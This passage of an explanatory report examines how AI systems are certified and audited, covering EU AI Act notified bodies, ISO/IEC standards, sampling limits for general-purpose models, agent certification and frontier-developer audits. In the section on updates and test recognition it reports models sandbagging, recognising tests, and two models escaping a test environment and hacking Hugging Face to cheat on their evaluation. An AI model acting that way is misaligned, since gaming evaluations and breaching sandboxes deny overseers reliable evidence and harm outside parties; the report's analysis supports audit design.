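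The argument is sound, but it does not settle how deep the audit should be. European Accreditation acknowledges that its members still need to agree which clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 apply when a product certifier audits a quality system under H1. Its report says that a two-stage initial audit is unnecessary for lifts, but the entry for AI has no such instruction. Accreditation bodies in two countries could therefore expect audits of different depth from certifiers accredited to the same standard.

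The choice may also matter less for medical AI. European Accreditation prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for medical devices too, for almost the same reasons, but notes that EU medical device law does not use accreditation to show that notified bodies are competent.

### Whether the preferred standard is binding

European Accreditation says its preferred standards have been mandatory since April 2023, with "no deviation permitted" unless a country's notifying authority has published a different choice. Jacobs and colleagues call the same standards "not legally binding", which is also correct because the two descriptions concern different parties.

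The association includes its list in a document that its members must follow. A national accreditation body therefore cannot choose another standard for Annex VII on its own, and a certifier seeking accreditation for this work will in practice have to meet ISO/IEC 17065. But the association cannot bind governments, so a country may choose another standard, and the EU could impose one. The EU's directive on ships' equipment already requires notified bodies to meet ISO/IEC 17065. Jacobs and colleagues report that neither the EU nor any member state had set a standard for Annex VII.

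Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065 also does not make a certifier a notified body. Under Article 32, a body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to satisfy the Act's requirements for notified bodies, but only where the standards cover those requirements. The Act separately requires liability insurance, suitable cybersecurity and staff who know the relevant types of AI.

### Checking the product without the organisation

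The case for ISO/IEC 17065 depends on the notified body examining both the AI system and the organisation behind it. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures available for each kind of regulated product and found that the original Act often did not guarantee this. Article 43(3) required providers to follow the procedure in the existing product law and added only Annex VII's points on technical documentation and testing. A toy maker could have a notified body examine a sample (module B) and then control production itself (module C), so no outsider had to check how the company managed its AI.

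They consider this a serious gap because a single examination cannot establish how a learning or opaque system will behave. Its performance may decline, or user feedback may make it more biased. An assessor therefore needs to know how the company would notice and respond to such changes, and must return to check whether it does. This is a good argument for surveillance, though an audit can more easily confirm that a monitoring procedure exists than that it catches the right problems.

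The Commission's proposed amendment of November 2025 would have added an assessment of the quality management system but deleted the points on technical documentation and testing. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite gap, because the notified body would no longer have to examine the AI itself if a maker chose module H, which relies on quality assurance.

They also criticise how the Act decides which products count as high-risk. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product law already requires third-party assessment, regardless of any extra danger from the AI. Their clearest example is custom-made medical devices, most of which are exempt from third-party assessment. AI safety components in those exempt devices are therefore not subject to the Act's high-risk requirements, even though software made to order for one patient could inform a decision that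 causes death if it is wrong.

Four employees of accreditation bodies wrote the article, and their employers have an institutional interest in more third-party assessment. That interest may have influenced the article, but the two gaps in Article 43(3) follow from the wording of the law, and lawmakers closed both.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the amendment on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk obligations were due to start. The article by Jacobs and colleagues, published ten days before the amendment took effect, still discussed the Commission's proposal.

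The adopted Article 43(3) adds assessment and surveillance of the quality management system (points 3 and 5 of Annex VII) and keeps the points on technical documentation and testing. When a notified body assesses a toy or lift, it must now cover both the AI and the organisation.

Some exceptions remain. Article 43 no longer covers machinery, so the maker of the factory press can still choose modules B and C, which include no audit of its quality system. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, including ones that reflect Article 17, but its new power does not extend to the choice of modules. Makers of some other products can still avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, if those standards also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The amendment also keeps the exemption for custom-made medical devices.

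Another exception could grow. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements for products covered by another law that gives equivalent protection. These limits can extend to Article 17. They must not reduce the overall level of protection, but their scope will depend largely on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence.

The deadlines moved as follows.

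| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as face identification and CV screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold in time exempts later units of the same model. The stadium company could therefore sell one camera system in November 2027 and keep selling that model without any assessment, as long as it does not change the design significantly. This gives companies a reason to release systems early and then avoid improving them. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

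### The supply of notified bodies and standards

EU countries have been able to designate notified bodies for AI since August 2025. Progress was slow, and the amendment cites late national frameworks for conformity assessment, along with late standards, as reasons for changing the Act.

Lawmakers tried to increase the supply of notified bodies by drawing on existing ones. A certifier can now make a single application to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this. Existing notified bodies for products may also assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act, if their earlier approval included a check of their independence and competence against certain parts of Article 31. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the published amendment, requires these bodies to apply for designation by 28 January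 2028.

That date falls six months before the obligations for products begin. The article sets a deadline for the application, but a recital describes the interim power as lasting 18 months, so it is unclear whether a lift certifier still waiting for a decision in August 2028 could assess AI.

The amendment also adds an annex of codes that define what each body may assess, by type of product, biometric use and technology. A body assessing the stadium cameras would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Generative AI has its own code, while "agentic AI" falls under emerging technologies. The codes should prevent a body that specialises in lift brakes from certifying face recognition, but they do not set out what an assessor must know to qualify for one.

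For some systems, the provider also cannot choose its assessor. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment and must delegate it to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly, so the arrangement adopts only part of the reform tested in Gujarat.

In May 2023 the Commission requested the harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Jacobs and colleagues described them as still pending in July 2026. A draft on quality management systems for the Act, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. In 2024 the two organisations also published CEN/CLC/TR 17894, a technical report that reviews methods for assessing the conformity of AI. It can help an assessor plan an assessment, but a technical report gives no presumption of compliance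 with the law.

The delays matter most for biometric systems. The interim power for existing notified bodies covers only AI in regulated products, so it does not help the stadium company. To sell a new design through the ordinary route after 2 December 2027, the company will need a notified body designated for biometric identification, unless there are standards or common specifications that it can apply in full.

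## Whether a general-purpose model can be certified as a product, 2023 to 2026

A notified body that assesses the stadium cameras knows what they are for, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot list all the products that other companies will build on it. The same model can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. To certify it the way it certifies a smoke alarm, a certification body would need a product with clear boundaries, stated requirements, a test that another assessor could repeat, and no changes to the product after the test. These four conditions are all hard to meet for general-purpose models, though not equally hard.

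### Where the model ends

For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the line between a "model" and a "system" is often unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

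On this definition, nobody can test a model by itself. To get an answer, an assessor needs an interface and settings, and usually instructions and filters, any of which can change the result. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court blamed the obscene output of the chatbot app AlienChat on its developers rather than on the underlying model, because the app's own components had elicited that output. AlienChat's users would have learned very little from a certificate for the underlying model.

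Certifiers have no agreed way to describe even ordinary AI systems. In 2026 ISO/IEC proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 26741, to address this. According to the proposal, descriptions vary in structure, terminology and detail, which makes it harder to plan assessments, work out which requirements apply and compare results. The standard would set the minimum contents of a description, including the system's boundaries, intended purpose and operating context. ISO/IEC 42007, the draft guide on AI schemes, does not set these minimum contents. Voting on the proposal closed on 16 July 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

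A developer could complete most of a product description for a general-purpose model by naming the version, settings, instructions and filters, but would find it hard to specify the intended purpose.

### Requirements without a fixed task

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, explains that the purpose matters because an assessor can calculate a narrow tool's accuracy against a task fixed in advance, but a general-purpose model's open-ended answers have no settled standard of correctness. For example, a number-plate reader is either right or wrong, but two competent detectives could disagree about whether a summary of a witness interview is any good.

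This is a good reason not to certify that a model is accurate or fair in general, but it applies less to narrow requirements. For example, a scheme could require a model to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes, and experts would largely agree on which answers fail. The scheme owner would then have to decide how many failures to tolerate and how an assessor could show that the model stays within that limit.

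### The sampling arithmetic

Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 uses. If a model failed at exactly that rate, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the assessor needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The model must therefore complete about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the assessor needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same conclusion. A failure-rate limit of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure.

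Running 30,000 prompts is easy, but grading the answers can be a bottleneck. In the tests for *SAGE* (2026), a paper on safeguards for generative AI, the hosted judge completed only 449 of 1,588 grading attempts, covering 375 different responses. Even 375 responses from a single model with no failures would show only that its failure rate is below about 0.8%. *SAGE* cautions that finding no failures on its prompts would not establish a negligible probability of failure.

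The bigger difficulty is that the arithmetic assumes independent trials drawn from the intended use. The stadium company can record a season of matches and sample faces from the recordings, but a model with no single intended use has no such population to sample. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise warns that these systems are hard to test across all realistic uses because people can apply them in many unanticipated contexts.

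For example, suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 medical questions and never fails on anything else. At a software company where 1% of questions are medical, it fails once in 100,000 uses and has about a 74% chance of passing the 30,000-trial test. In a clinic's app where half the questions are medical, it fails once in 2,000 uses and will almost certainly fail the test. The model is the same in both places, so the result depends on the mix of questions the assessor chose.

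A developer could sample the logs of its own service, which may be the best population available. But the logs cover past users, leave out companies that run the model elsewhere, and include few people trying to cause harm. Such people keep trying prompts until one works, rather than sending them at random, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to what they can achieve.

### Updates and models that recognise tests

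*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their behaviour. The paper proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

In one respect, a model is easier to certify than a smoke alarm, because all copies of the same parameters are identical and a certifier needs to test only one. A certificate could name a dated version and lapse when the developer retires it. This works best for a model that customers run on their own computers, because the developer of a hosted service can change the filters and instructions without changing the model's name.

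The test itself is harder to defend, because it predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. Some recent models show signs of recognising tests. Brundage and colleagues list deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, and overfitting to known test questions among the threats to a valid evaluation. Keeping the questions secret helps against overfitting but makes it harder for another certifier to repeat the test.

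*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes a more extreme case that OpenAI confirmed in July. Two of its models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. A larger sample does not fix this kind of problem. If a model recognises all 30,000 trials as tests, the assessor has sampled only its behaviour under test, rather than its behaviour in use.

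### The case for a certificate

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators demand proof of safety without defining what would count as proof. They propose a two-stage statistical certification. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which the system must behave consistently. An assessor then samples that range and certifies the system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. The assessor needs no access to the model's internals and can rerun the test after each material update.

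The RoMA method takes one input, makes many slightly altered copies and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, the assessor can estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never does so in the sample. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs and averages the results. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

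The method suits language models less well. When researchers simulated typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still close, within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in one comparison. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the guarantee holds again, and stating what remains uncertified. Their method also does not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or inputs outside the chosen range.

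The paper's worked example is an emergency braking system limited to one failure in a billion hours. A developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, but for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the result is more than two quintillion samples. Testing cannot practically show that a system meets such a strict limit without strong assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

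Even so, Levy and Perl are right that a certificate with a stated limit and input range contains a claim that a second assessor could refute, while process documents rarely contain one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds the commercial argument that certified systems can enter foreign markets more easily and avoid duplicate checks. It favours certifying both the product and the management system.

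*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) proposes a certificate that limits the probability that a language model will give an answer outside a chosen subject, such as health, whatever the prompt. The method limits how far the model can diverge from a second model that stays on the subject. Nobody can list every off-topic answer, so in practice the certificate is based on a finite set of them. It does not show that on-topic answers are correct.

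Both methods restrict what the certificate covers. A model that can answer only health questions has something close to an intended use, but it is no longer general-purpose.

### What the EU chose

In negotiations that ended in December 2023, EU lawmakers gave general-purpose models a separate chapter in the AI Act (Articles 51 to 56). A developer can put a model on the market without assessment by a notified body, a certificate or CE marking, the mark that shows a product meets EU requirements. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

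The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Until harmonised standards exist, they can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

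These duties continue as the model changes, so they suit frequent updates better than a certificate for one version. Developers still do most of the testing. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff. A private certifier with that workload would have to convince an accreditation body that it had enough competent staff.

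Conformity assessment does apply once someone builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system. The provider of a CV-screening tool, for example, must assess the whole tool, including any model it rents. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use also takes on the provider's duties. The EU thus ties assessment to the point at which a company gives a model an intended purpose, although that company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

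### Other things to assess

ISO/IEC 17065 covers services and processes as well as products, and related standards cover organisations and claims. An assessor therefore has several alternatives to certifying the model.

| What the assessor examines | Standard for the assessor | What a reader learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished application | ISO/IEC 17065 | Whether one configuration meets limits for a stated use | Other uses of the same model |
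| A hosted service | ISO/IEC 17065 | Whether the model, filters and monitoring meet requirements together | Copies that run outside the service |
| The developer's process | ISO/IEC 17065 | Whether releases go through the required steps | Whether those steps catch every danger |
| The management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Whether the organisation manages its AI work properly | How well any particular model performs |
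| A specific claim | ISO/IEC 17029 | Whether the evidence supports the claim | Anything the developer chose not to claim |

The finished application is usually the best candidate for a product certificate. For example, a clinic that uses a model to sort appointment requests can sample real requests, count dangerous errors and repeat the test when its supplier changes the model. But certifying each application separately is expensive. Thousands of small companies might each test for the same fault in the same model, and few of them could fix it.

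Certifying the developer's process spreads that cost and suits a product that changes every month. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) recommended emphasising governance criteria that last, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. It also noted that outsiders cannot learn how thoroughly a company tested its system just by using it, so inspecting its process from the inside has value. But a developer might follow every required step and still release a dangerous model because none of the tests covered the danger.

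Most AI certificates announced by developers of general-purpose models, such as Amazon's, cover management systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025.

ISO/IEC 17029, published in 2019, sets requirements for bodies that check claims. A familiar example is a company's statement of its greenhouse gas emissions. The standard uses "verification" for claims about things that have already happened and "validation" for claims about an intended future use. According to a summary in iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, the European technical report on assessing AI includes claims among the things an assessor can examine.

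Suppose a developer claims that a named version of its model refused 4,950 of 5,000 listed requests on 1 November. A verifier can inspect the records and rerun the requests. It does not need to know how people will use the model, and a later update does not make the claim false. However, the developer may have picked requests that are easy to refuse. Unlike a certificate, the verifier's statement also does not cover the model for a future period.

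Accountants could do similar work under ISAE 3000, their standard for assurance on matters other than financial statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests using it to report on whether a particular AI system has kept to its mandate.

### Certificates for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions such as sending emails or editing files. It can be easier to certify than the model inside it because its seller has given it a job and a set of tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for agents, launched the AIUC-1 certification scheme in 2025. The scheme has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. AIUC tests each agent against thousands of adversarial scenarios and repeats technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

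The scheme's "accredited" auditors are not accredited for AIUC-1 in the sense used by ISO/IEC 17065. Schellman (2026) announced that it was the first accredited auditor, a status AIUC gave it. Schellman's accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body, is for ISO/IEC 42001. The British certifier BSI also audits companies' controls for the scheme, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists three accreditations, all for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC itself runs the technical tests and issues the certificates.

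Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC also writes the requirements and sells the insurance that certification makes available. ISO/IEC 17065 permits some of this overlap, but an accredited body would have to show an outsider how it controls the conflicts of interest. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own business. This gives them a better incentive than Gujarat's pollution auditors had, but only for agents that AIUC insures.

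The object of certification is also vague. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition, although a revision of ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary should address the term. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools and model versions the audit covered, since a certificate for "the agent" usually won't match what they use.

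### Audits of the developer

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company. They argue that harm can come from models that a developer uses only internally, from weak security and from bad decisions, and that isolated tests of a model cannot cover all of this. The first of their four levels of assurance matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. Only the fourth could rule out significant deception, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The paper's contributors include staff of AIUC, the testing company UL Solutions and the evaluation non-profit METR, all of which could gain work from such audits.

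METR has carried out several outside reviews of Anthropic's claims. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

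METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did more than check a report. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data and computing and staffing records, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies.

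That question concerns the speed of a company's research, so a product test could not have answered it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, but readers still have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

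On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that will make outside audits compulsory. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state mandate of its kind. It applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must commission an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

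Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with the Act's obligations and the company's internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) quotes a duty to audit compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which each developer writes for itself. As the law firm Akerman noted before the signing, the law does not empower the state to decide which models are good or bad, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows its stated protocols. A company with modest protocols could therefore pass more easily than one that sometimes breaks its ambitious protocols.

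The Illinois law requires competent auditors, checks for conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer still hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.
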